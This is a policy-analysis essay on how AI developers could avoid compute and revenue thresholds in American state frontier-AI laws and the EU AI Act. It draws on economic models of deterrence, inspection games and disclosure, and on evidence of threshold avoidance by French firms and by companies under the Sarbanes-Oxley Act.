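A developer can also argue that its model is not a kind the law covers. The state laws apply only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data and "designed for generality of output". A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on only genetic sequences would probably fall outside them, even if it could help somebody design a pathogen. The rescinded executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for such models. The European guidelines also exclude narrow models, including ones that only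 transcribe speech or forecast the weather, but this exclusion is based on the model's capabilities, while the American definition depends partly on the developer's intent.

The EU also lets a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations seek an exemption by arguing that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, this argument gets stronger each year for a model of fixed size. The provider must prove its case, partly with its own benchmark results and forecasts, so it has a reason to report weak ones. The guidelines limit this risk by keeping the provider's duties in force while the Commission considers the request, barring the provider from relying on safeguards it has added, and letting the Commission reverse an approval that rested on misleading information.

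### Whether thresholds are worth keeping

Since developers have so many lawful ways to stay below a threshold, some critics would abandon thresholds. Hooker, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objects that many techniques "dramatically improve performance" without adding to training compute. Ball's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) makes an economic argument. Some American banking rules depend on a bank's size, and banks that stay small to avoid them give up growth they want. AI developers want to spend less on compute anyway, so a compute threshold rewards them for something they already do. Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year after GPT-4's release, with roughly an eighteenth as many parameters. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more of the industry. If governments keep raising it, he argues, it will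 cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities unregulated.

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. Without one, according to Transformer's article, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which many start-ups could not afford. The article also predicts that new dangers will appear first in the models with the most compute. On that view, a threshold is meant to catch a dangerous ability when it first emerges, and it can do so even if smaller models acquire the same ability a year later. Ball's examples concern that later spread, so both sides could be right about different periods.

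The shift towards reinforcement learning and run-time compute has changed the arguments since then. It became visible in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ball thought SB 1047 would not have covered either of the first two o1 models. The newer laws count reinforcement learning, so that part of the shift now raises a developer's total. This helps the case for thresholds but weakens Heim and Koessler's version, which would have excluded reinforcement learning. It also makes the total harder to interpret, because the laws count an operation of reinforcement learning the same as an operation of pre-training, and the scaling laws behind the thresholds do not establish that the two contribute equally to ability.

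Run-time compute supports the critics' case, because it makes models more capable but does not count towards the thresholds. Transformer's article suggests counting it, or extending the rules to any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. An early draft of SB 1047 took the second approach, covering models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a test would also cover distilled models, but developers would have to know a model's abilities before they could tell whether the law applied. Among current laws, only the European Act has a comparable power.

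The practical disagreement is smaller than the articles' titles suggest. Ball accepts reporting requirements for models at the frontier of compute, and the state laws mainly require publishing and reporting. Thresholds still seem a reasonable way to find the few companies that train the largest models, but they are a much less reliable basis for assuming that everyone else's models are safe.

### Avoidance and ordinary cost-saving

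None of these works names a developer that kept a model below a threshold to escape a rule. Pistillo and Villalobos, Harned, and Ball all write about what developers could do. The lack of named cases is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because they wrote before any of the three state laws took effect, they were not looking for cases, and a developer that succeeded would have had no report to file.

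Using these techniques does not show that a company is trying to stay below a threshold. Researchers published kickstarting in 2018 and DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, in 2019, years before any government set a compute threshold. A company that distils a large model today usually wants a model that is cheaper to run.

Better evidence would be a choice that disadvantages the developer and makes sense only because of the threshold. Larkmoor might stop a run at 9.7 × 10^25 operations with the loss still falling and two more weeks on the chips already paid for. Or it might keep a profitable model out of Europe and sell only the student there. Even these choices could have innocent explanations, such as a fault in the training data or a copyright dispute, and only internal messages or planning documents would likely settle the matter.

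Motive is irrelevant under the state definitions, so a developer that is actually below the threshold is outside the rules whatever its reason. Motive matters more when legislators revise those rules. A lower threshold or a test of ability would bring back models whose developers were only saving money, but developers that were deliberately staying below the old threshold may stay below the new one too. Legislators could then borrow from tax law and disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to stay below a threshold, but the state would have to prove that purpose, largely from the company's own records.

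## Company structure, revenue and the definition of a developer

A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations is still exempt from most of the American duties if it and its affiliates took in $500 million or less in the preceding calendar year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets no civil penalty for neglecting the few duties that remain. The three state laws do not define "control" or "gross revenue", two of the terms in the revenue test.

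### Whose revenue counts

All three states define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. American securities rules use almost the same wording and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. Courts have not yet decided whether the state laws follow that definition or require majority ownership. An investor with 30 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint most of the board would control the company under the first test but not the second.

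The simplest evasion fails on either test. Larkmoor could move its training into one subsidiary, Larkmoor Training, which sells nothing, and leave its customers with another, Larkmoor Products. The two have the same parent, so they are affiliates and the customers' payments count. A foreign parent makes no difference, because the definition has no geographical limit. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. A frontier developer with no sales is therefore large if it belongs to a foreign carmaker with $20 billion in revenue. The answer could be less clear for a parent with revenue nearer $500 million, since its accounts might be in another currency and run to the end of March, and the statutes specify no exchange rate.

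Combining the companies' revenues does not give them all the same duties, however. Larkmoor Training becomes a large frontier developer, but Larkmoor Products does not, because it trained nothing. If Larkmoor Products releases the model, the group could argue that Larkmoor Training never deployed it and so owed no transparency report. The state could reply that Larkmoor Training deployed the model by giving it to Larkmoor Products, since deploying means making a model available to a "third party". It is unclear from the statutes whether a sister company is a third party. Larkmoor Training would still need a framework, because that duty does not depend on a release.

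The affiliate rule applies only to revenue, so it does not combine affiliates' compute. Suppose one Larkmoor subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a sister company trains it further with 4 × 10^25. The total is over 10^26, but neither company used that much alone. New York and Illinois could treat the sisters as one developer, because both states define "person" to include a group "acting in concert". California's act does not define "person", but courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, so a court could well decide that the parent had trained the model.

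Joint ventures are harder to classify. Larkmoor and two partners, each with $1 billion in revenue, might each own a third of a venture that trains a model and sells nothing. If no partner controls the venture, it has no affiliates whose revenue can be added, so it does not count as large. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) includes a group acting in concert in its definition of a person, so a regulator could treat the three partners as one group and count all $3 billion. But the definition also lists a joint venture as a person in its own right, which supports looking at the venture alone. Illinois uses the same wording, and California uses neither phrase.

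When a model is trained under contract, it can be unclear who "has trained" it. A cloud company that only rents out chips has a good argument that its customer did. The answer is less obvious if Larkmoor pays a contractor with $50 million in revenue to choose the data and run the whole training. If the contractor alone is the developer, Larkmoor's revenue counts only if Larkmoor controls the contractor, and an ordinary contract gives it control of one project, not of the contractor's company. The European guidelines attribute work done on a provider's behalf to the provider, but the state laws have no equivalent rule. Larkmoor would still find it hard to deny that it "used" computing power it ordered and paid for.

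Licensing leaves a wider gap. Larkmoor could license a model's weights to an unrelated phone company for $200 million a year, and the phone company could earn $4 billion from the product. A licence does not normally give either company control of the other, so the phone company's revenue would not count towards Larkmoor's. If Larkmoor has no other sales, its revenue is below $500 million. The phone company is not a frontier developer because it trained nothing, so neither company has to publish a framework.

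The affiliate rule does not cover a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales unless one of its investors controls it. Money from investors is not revenue, so such a laboratory might raise $5 billion, spend $2 billion of it on training and still be a small developer in law. Interest on its savings may be an exception. At 4 per cent, $12.5 billion in the bank earns $500 million a year, and the statutes do not specify whether that interest counts as gross revenue.

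### What counts as revenue, and when

Companies and journalists use several figures for what a company earns. Suppose a customer signs a three-year contract with Larkmoor on 1 October for $360 million and pays the first year's $120 million in advance. Larkmoor's bookings, the value of the contracts it has signed, go up by $360 million and its cash by $120 million. Its booked revenue, which it records in its accounts as it delivers the service, goes up by only $30 million by the end of the year. Booked revenue is the most natural meaning of "gross revenues". A run rate is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it is a projection of annual revenue.

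The difference is large for a fast-growing company. If Larkmoor earns $20 million in January and its monthly revenue grows by 10 per cent a month, it earns $57 million in December. Its run rate is then $685 million, but its revenue for the year is only $428 million, so it is not a large frontier developer in the second year. It earns $1.34 billion in that second year and becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January of the third, when its run rate is already above $2 billion.

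A test based on run rate would have covered Larkmoor from September of the first year, and a test based on revenue over the previous twelve months would have covered it from February of the second. Under the actual rule, Larkmoor can release frontier models throughout the second year without a framework or risk summaries, even if nobody manipulates anything. Illinois's audit requirement applies later still, because the General Assembly gave companies 90 days after they first qualify as large.

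Sales through cloud partners add another uncertainty. Suppose Larkmoor earns $250 million directly, and a cloud company's customers pay another $300 million to use Larkmoor's models. The cloud company keeps $90 million of that. Under American accounting rules, the amount Larkmoor records as revenue depends mainly on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. If Larkmoor does, it records the full $300 million as revenue and the $90 million as a cost, which is called gross treatment, and its total revenue is $550 million. If the cloud company does, Larkmoor records only the $210 million it receives, for a total of $460 million. The word "gross" in the statutes does not clearly resolve this, because in the second case the customers' payments were never Larkmoor's revenue.

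Splitting a company can raise its total revenue if sales between the parts are counted. If Larkmoor Training charges Larkmoor Products $300 million for a model and Products earns $400 million from customers, their revenues add up to $700 million. Group accounts would leave out the internal payment and show $400 million. The statutes refer to what the affiliates "collectively had", which fits the group figure better, but they do not mention internal sales.

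### How $100 million became $500 million

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase to $500 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee said the two tiers were meant to put stricter duties on companies with more resources, but it gave no calculation for the $500 million figure, which looks like the result of bargaining. If Larkmoor had been growing at the same rate beforehand, it would have counted as large two years earlier under the old threshold.

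New York eventually adopted the same revenue figure. Its 2025 bill had no revenue test and measured developers by their spending on computing, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the compromise kept some of New York's provisions. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. The old test would have covered a laboratory that spends $2 billion on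 training frontier models and sells nothing, but the new test exempts it from the fuller duties.

California's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited public comments until the end of May 2026, and the state's list of agency reports showed no filing as of August.

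The department's task is to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" developers, so it could recommend covering laboratories that have plenty of money but few sales. A test based on last year's revenue lets developers know early whether the law covers them, but outsiders cannot easily check this because private companies need not publish their accounts. New York's office must include any recommended changes in its yearly reports from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same from 2029. New York's office could probably also use its rulemaking power to define control and gross revenue.

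### Whether revenue is the right test

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue for thresholds based on revenue instead of compute or cost. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in the kind of start-up that revenue thresholds would exempt. Their main objection to cost thresholds is that developers increasingly build on one another's work. If one company spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another trained for $40 million, it is unclear what the new model cost. They estimate that up to 90 per cent of a model's true cost comes before the final training run. For one model that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, they estimate that the final run cost under $1,000 and all the research behind it cost close to $1 billion.

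Revenue avoids that problem, and a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. But Appenzeller and Perault warn that a low revenue threshold would still burden start-ups, and they criticise a Colorado proposal that set one at $5 million. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favours SB 53's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue as clear and narrow for now, though it expects the compute threshold to become outdated.

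Opponents of revenue tests argue that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report cautioned against general thresholds based on developer size. It cited DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. It also warned that such thresholds could cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by applying the revenue test only to developers that have already met the compute test. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations relied on the report when they asked for a law based on "model risk, not developer size". The associations represent many of the large companies that a revenue test singles out, so their interests were roughly the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's.

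Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens. That is probably true of small companies in general, but it is a weak argument for this exemption, which only matters to companies that have already started training a model above 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run costs roughly $70 million, and a company that can pay for it can afford to write a framework. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future.

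Legislators could keep the revenue test and add an alternative test based on a company's total yearly spending on computing. This would cover the well-funded laboratory, and probably also the developer that licenses its model to a much larger seller. Appenzeller and Perault's objection would have less force against this test, because adding up one company's computing bills is much easier than dividing the cost of one model among several developers.

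### Whether companies have reorganised to avoid the test

A fast-growing AI company is unlikely to turn customers away to keep its revenue below $500 million, even if firms in some other industries limit their growth to avoid rules. Small changes are more plausible. A company heading for $505 million could delay a $10 million contract from December to January and gain a year's exemption, or rewrite its agreement with a cloud partner so that it records only its net share. But private companies also want to show investors high revenue, and a company that gave investors the gross figure but used the net figure to claim an exemption would leave two conflicting numbers on record.

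Neither the California committee's analysis nor Appenzeller and Perault's essay names an AI company that has reorganised to avoid a reporting duty. Both date from before SB 53 took effect, so they don't cover what companies have done since. A new subsidiary or joint venture would be weak evidence of avoidance on its own, because companies also create them to raise money, reduce tax or limit liability.

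## What economic models predict about honest reporting

There is little direct evidence of avoidance in AI, so economic theory is one way to judge when a developer would gain from it. Economists have long studied taxpayers, polluters and others who report on themselves. Their basic models assume that a company cares only about money and knows how likely it is to be caught.

### Fines and the chance of detection

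Suppose Larkmoor leaves a worrying test result out of its transparency report and so releases its AI model three months early, which earns it an extra $100 million. In the approach that Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) introduced, the company weighs this gain against the penalty it can expect. Misreporting pays if

gain > chance of detection × fine

A fine of $1 million, California's maximum, would not deter Larkmoor even if detection were certain. A fine of $900 million would deter it if the chance of detection were above one in nine (about 11 per cent), because the expected penalty would then exceed $100 million.

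A regulator can make up for a lower chance of detection with a higher fine. Inspections cost money and a higher fine costs the state almost nothing, so Becker suggested very high penalties and few inspections, according to the summary of his argument in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002). This works only up to the amount the company can pay. If Larkmoor had only $200 million, a $900 million fine would deter it no more than a $200 million one, and the chance of detection would have to be 50 per cent to deter it.

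A fixed maximum fine also deters less as the gains from misreporting grow. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a general model of audits and penalties, gives the example of Chinese export-control fines set at five to ten times the illicit turnover. If Larkmoor's fine were five to ten times its gain, a 10 to 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter misreporting, however large the gain.

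Becker's formula, as used here, lets Larkmoor keep the $100 million after the state finds out. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models misreporting by AI agents, assumes that the cheat loses the gain as well. Leaving aside the cost of preparing the reports, honesty is then the better choice if

chance of detection × (gain + fine) ≥ gain

With a $900 million fine, the required chance of detection falls only slightly, from 11 to 10 per cent. A $1 million fine can now deter false reporting, but only if the state detects 99 per cent of false reports.

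The chance of detection depends on what auditors inspect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses India's data-protection law, gives the example of a hypothetical auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a flaw in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a particular flaw is then 32 per cent in one audit and 69 per cent over three yearly audits. At those rates, a fine would have to be about $313 million to deter Larkmoor with one audit, or $146 million with three.

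Even when a penalty deters companies that weigh the risks, a company that cheats anyway still has a good chance of success. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models countries that agree to restrain AI development. In its example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating no better than cooperation, but a country that cheats still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. A regulator worried about one catastrophic concealment would therefore want a much higher chance of detection than deterrence requires.

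### When audits cost the regulator money

The formula treats the chance of detection as given, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A regulator has more reason to audit if it expects false reports than if it expects honest ones. Economists model this as an inspection game, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, cover cases where the inspected party supplies the data and can manipulate them to hide a violation, which is close to an AI developer's position.

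Suppose an audit costs the regulator $2 million and always detects a false report. An undetected false report does $20 million of harm to the public, which the regulator counts as its own loss. The fine is $900 million, but the regulator does not count it as a benefit because the money goes to the treasury. The table gives both sides' results in millions of dollars.

| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
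|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor misreports | Larkmoor −800, regulator −2 | Larkmoor +100, regulator −20 |
| Larkmoor reports honestly | Larkmoor 0, regulator −2 | Larkmoor 0, regulator 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator always audits, Larkmoor reports honestly, so the audits waste money. If the regulator stops auditing, Larkmoor misreports, and the regulator has reason to audit again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that make the other side's two options equally good.

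Larkmoor's average result is 100 − 900 × (audit rate) if it misreports and zero if it reports honestly. The two are equal when the audit rate is 1/9, or 11.1 per cent. The regulator loses 2 if it audits and 20 × (misreporting rate) if it does not. These losses are equal when the misreporting rate is 1/10.

Tsebelis's result is that a higher fine leads to less auditing but the same amount of cheating. At first the higher fine makes Larkmoor more honest. The regulator then finds fewer false reports and cuts back on audits, so misreporting becomes attractive again and returns to 10 per cent. Tsebelis applied the argument to regulated industries in general and concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the regulator's incentives, which cheaper audits do in this example.

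| Change to the example | Reports audited | Reports that are false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 10% |
| Fine doubled to $1.8 billion | 5.6% | 10% |
| Audit cost halved to $1 million | 11.1% | 5% |
| Audit cost raised to $25 million | 0% | 100% |
| Fine cut to $1 million | 100% | 100% |

The fourth row follows a case that Franckx analyses, in which an inspection costs more than it is worth to the agency. The agency then never inspects and the company never complies, whatever the fine. A new office with very few staff, such as New York's, could easily be in that position because it would have to hire outside experts to check a training run.

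The main objection to Tsebelis's result is that a regulator can commit to an audit rate in advance. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that an inspector who commits to exactly the mixed-equilibrium rate gets lawful behaviour, because the inspector could otherwise raise the rate slightly and make cheating unprofitable. If Larkmoor knows that the regulator will audit 12 per cent of reports whatever happens, it would lose $8 million on average by misreporting, so it always reports honestly. The regulator's average loss falls from $2 million a report to $240,000. The size of the fine also matters again. If the regulator could afford to audit only 6 per cent of reports, a $900 million fine would not deter Larkmoor, but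 a $1.8 billion fine would.

The commitment is hard to keep because audits look wasteful once every report is honest, and Tsebelis expects the enforcer to cut back. A legislature can remove that temptation by fixing the rate in law, as Illinois has done with its yearly audits. Audits at a fixed rate can still be unannounced. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI companies delete people's data, assumes that each side chooses without seeing the other's move because audits are often unannounced. A regulator could announce that it will audit one report in eight and choose which ones at random.

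Some regulators may be unable to commit to random audits. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, studies an inspector who approves or refuses actions and cannot levy fines. When the inspector has limited power to commit, the inspector's best equilibrium has no random inspections, so each case is either certain to be inspected or not inspected at all. An AI regulator might apply this by checking every developer whose reported compute is within 30 per cent of the threshold. Committing in advance is also less useful when the offender acts first and openly, a case that *Commitment versus Flexibility* examines. For example, if a large developer publishes no framework, the regulator can already see that and only has to decide how to respond.

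Tsebelis defended his result in *Penalty and Crime* (1993), obtaining it again with incomplete information and with more than two choices for each side. Franckx's later analysis supports each side in part, because small changes in a fine do not affect the mix of behaviour but large ones can shift the company to a different level of compliance. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds the game with findings mostly from British criminal justice, concludes that severity may reduce offending, though less reliably than rewards for obeying the law. Laboratory experiments also support only half of Tsebelis's prediction. According to the literature review in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), higher punishments did reduce inspections, but offenders responded to punishments more than the equilibrium predicts. His claim that fines do not reduce offending therefore seems too strong,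 but his argument is a good reason not to raise fines while letting the audit budget shrink.

All these versions require a report to audit. A regulator would have to sample companies instead of reports to find developers that wrongly place themselves below the threshold.

### Staying just below a threshold

A developer can also avoid the duties by using less compute to train its model. Much of the cost of complying is fixed once a model is above the threshold of 10^26 operations, since a transparency report takes about as much work for a model trained with 1.05 × 10^26 operations as for one trained with 2 × 10^26. Suppose this fixed cost is $5 million per model. The table shows three developers that would like to train above the threshold.

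| Compute the developer would choose with no rule | Profit lost by cutting back to 10^26 | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10^26 | $0.5 million | Cut back |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $8 million | Comply |
| 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | Comply |

A developer that has chosen its most profitable size earns almost nothing extra from the last few operations, so a small cut loses it little profit, but the loss rises with the square of the cut. In this example, every developer that would have chosen a size between the threshold and about 1.16 × 10^26 operations stops at the threshold instead. Larger developers keep their planned size and pay the $5 million. The model therefore predicts a cluster of developers at or just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Economists have looked for this pattern in other industries. If complying cost $20 million, the affected range would be twice as wide and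 reach 1.32 × 10^26.

The prediction is probably weaker for AI than for industries with thousands of slow-growing firms. Few companies train models of this size, and at fourfold growth a year they pass through the affected range in under six weeks. Staying below the threshold would mean giving up that growth.

The model also assumes that developers obey the rule once they are above the threshold. Suppose the smallest developer in the table could understate its compute with a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million fine. Lying would cost it $100,000 on average, compared with $500,000 for cutting back and $5 million for complying. When enforcement is that weak, the deterrence formula predicts that developers will report false totals and that hardly any will reduce their actual compute. A narrow but defensible counting method could cost even less than lying, since it carries little risk of a fine.

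This makes a cluster of reported totals hard to interpret. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn by trial and error how close to a threshold to operate, and that copy profitable competitors more readily when the rule is easy to compute. The paper separates firms' actual conduct from the signal the regulator sees, because an earlier version of the model could produce apparent clustering when the signal had only become less noisy. In AI, too, several reported totals of 9.8 × 10^25 might reflect smaller training runs or only a shared way of counting.

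### What readers can learn from silence

The models so far concern duties a developer would prefer to avoid, but a company with good results has a reason to publish them even if no law requires it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces the theory of this voluntary disclosure to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, which found that under certain conditions everyone discloses everything.

Suppose five developers have tested their AI models and found that they refuse 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If none of them publishes, a buyer assumes each model scores the average, 50. The developer with 90 publishes to show that its model is better than that. The average of the remaining four is 40, so the developers with 70 and 50 publish too. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Buyers can then infer that the silent developer's result is 10. Economists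 call this process unravelling, and it is why silence normally suggests a poor result.

Unravelling requires what economists call hard information, such as an audited statement, which a company can withhold but cannot fake. If nobody can check the figures, the developer with 10 per cent can claim 90. Buyers then have no reason to believe any claim, so they go back to assuming 50 for all five.

Readers must also know that the company has the information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that, across a series of models, unravelling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none. Suppose each of the five developers has only a 50 per cent chance of having run the test. A developer that publishes nothing may then have no result to publish, so buyers assume a score of about 41 for it. Developers with scores of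 50 or more publish, while those with 30 or 10 stay silent and look better than they are. A law that made every developer run the same named test would rule out this explanation for silence. Without such a law, a duty to publish all results gives a developer a reason not to run a test that it expects to fail.

Disclosure may also harm a company by revealing trade secrets or helping attackers. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that full unravelling is fragile in such settings. It depends on readers assuming the worst about any company that stays silent, even though no company does so under full unravelling. It also fails a standard test of stability whenever an outcome with partial disclosure is possible. Disclosure can create legal risk too. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability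 when they share information about risks, because companies may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress it. They also suggested giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies.

Finally, the classical theory assumes that every company wants to move its readers' beliefs in the same direction, but AI developers often want different audiences to believe different things. A high compute total makes Larkmoor look powerful to investors but also brings it under the law, so it might tell investors the total and say nothing to the regulator. Investors and the regulator therefore can't interpret silence in the same way.

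*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) considers unravelling incomplete in the market for AI systems, because suppliers can publish favourable benchmarks and say less about limitations and safety risks. It compares this with food labelling, where makers of healthier products disclose voluntarily and many others do not. Compulsory labels reveal the bad attributes too. Compulsory reports still need checking, however, because a false label is no better than a missing one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Governor Newsom appointed, favours publication partly because it lets journalists and academic researchers help hold companies to clear standards.

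### What the models leave out

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds reputation to the simple deterrence formula, so a company complies if complying costs less than the chance of detection times the sum of the fine and the reputational loss. If exposure would cost Larkmoor $400 million in lost customers on top of a $1 million fine, a 25 per cent chance of detection would deter it. Better detection would then deter far more than a higher fine, because doubling the chance of detection doubles the expected loss, while doubling the fine raises the amount at stake only from $401 million to $402 million. But this reputational loss occurs only if customers learn of the lie, and they may never hear about a false statement in a confidential summary. Concern for reputation can also discourage honesty, since Larkmoor may lose customers by truthfully reporting a serious incident.

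Honest errors also weaken deterrence. The formula assumes that a truthful company never pays a fine, but Larkmoor could miscount its compute in good faith and the regulator could mistake the error for a lie. Larkmoor is therefore deterred only by the amount that lying adds to its expected fine. If a false report has a 12 per cent chance of a $900 million fine and an honest one has a 2 per cent chance, lying adds $90 million, which is less than the $100 million gain. The states' good-faith defence reduces the risk for honest companies, but it also lets a dishonest company claim it made a mistake.

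The models also treat a company as one person who receives the gain and pays the fine, which leaves out criminal liability. The employee who signs a false report gets little of the $100 million and could go to prison if a criminal law applies. That threat might deter the employee even when the company could easily afford the fine. But a manager whose bonus depends on the release date might hide a bad test result even though the company can expect to lose by it.

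## Evidence from other industries with self-reporting and thresholds

Other industries have had reporting thresholds for decades, so economists have tested these predictions on thousands of firms. They have found plenty of avoidance, but in some of the best-documented cases, firms changed their reports far more than their behavior.

### French firms with 49 employees

For many years, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. Economists test whether firms avoid such a threshold by looking for bunching, an unusual concentration of firms just below it. They count the firms of each size and fit a smooth curve to the sizes well away from the threshold, where the rule should have little effect on how large firms choose to be. Then they extend the curve through the sizes near the threshold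 and compare it with the actual count.

For firm sizes, the curve is usually a power law:

number of firms with n employees ∝ n^(−β)

If β is 2, firms with 50 employees should be only 4 per cent rarer than firms with 49, so a steep drop between the two needs some other explanation. Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 firms with 45 to 49 employees, but there are actually 1,400. If about 400 firms are also missing just above the threshold, the most likely explanation is that firms that would have been slightly larger stayed below it. Researchers can also use the excess to estimate the rule's cost, because a more expensive rule keeps down firms that would have grown further past the threshold.

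*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) applies this reasoning to French firms between 1995 and 2007. Unusually many firms had just under 50 employees, a pattern absent from American data, and unusually few had just over. Above that gap, firm sizes follow a power law again, but there are fewer firms than the pattern below the threshold would predict, as if the rules made every worker in a larger firm more expensive. From that shortfall, Garicano and his colleagues estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. In their model, this lowers French GDP by 3.4 per cent, or by 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. A brief from the French policy institute IPP (2022) puts the larger figure at €92 billion for 2019.

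Studies of this threshold mostly took firm sizes from the firms' own tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, instead counted employees from social security records, which employers file for each worker and which determine that worker's pension. The spike at 49 disappears in those records. The two sources define size differently, since the tax form asks for an average headcount and the main payroll measure converts part-time work into full-time jobs. But a plain payroll headcount on 31 December shows no spike either, so the definitions can't explain the difference. Askenazy and colleagues conclude that many employers declared too few people.

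Firms could easily under-report their workforce. The figure in French labour law depended on each employee's hours and type of contract, and on whether a temporary worker was replacing somebody on leave. Neither the workers nor the unions could see all the contracts, and in practice nobody punished a false declaration. Whether a firm had a works council depended on the number it had put on its tax form, although the law required a different count, so a firm could avoid having one by writing 49 on the form.

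If firms were hiding employees and growing anyway, the rules cost the economy much less than 3.4 per cent of GDP. Askenazy and colleagues also followed firms over time and found signs that the threshold had only limited effects on growth. Garicano and colleagues had considered evasion and reported that their results still held. The payroll comparison seems the stronger evidence, because employers cannot easily manipulate its measure of size. By then the French government had used the high estimates to justify a 2019 law that softened the thresholds.

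Bunching in reported sizes may come from false reporting, from firms actually keeping their size down, or from both. Telling these apart requires a second, independent measure of size. If the bunching is just as large in that measure, the firms really did stay small. If it disappears, they misreported, and if it is smaller but still present, some firms stayed small and others misreported.

### American companies below $75 million

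American companies near a different threshold did change their behaviour. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals, requires managers to assess their company's internal financial controls and an outside auditor to report on that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. Some managers may have hoped that the delay would become permanent, and the auditor requirement did still apply only to companies at or above $75 million when Dharmapala (2016) described it in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*.

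Companies had a reason to keep their float below the threshold for Section 404 compliance. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used the threshold as a natural experiment and found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative but imposed costs, and on balance lowered the market value of small firms. An earlier version also found that audit fees doubled in the first year, and suggested that some companies had manipulated their 2004 float to avoid the rule.

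Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, examined how companies did this. Their sample covers 6,946 firm-years (one company in one year) for companies worth up to $150 million. They compared companies still outside the rule with companies already inside it, before the act (1999 to 2001) and after the first postponement (2003 to 2005). The $75 million threshold hardly mattered to the companies inside, which makes them a reasonable comparison group. For most of that period, they could leave only by shrinking below $25 million in both revenue and float for two years. After the postponement, the chance that a company outside the rule would still be below $75 million a year later rose by 8.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group. About 77 per cent of the whole sample ended the year below the threshold.

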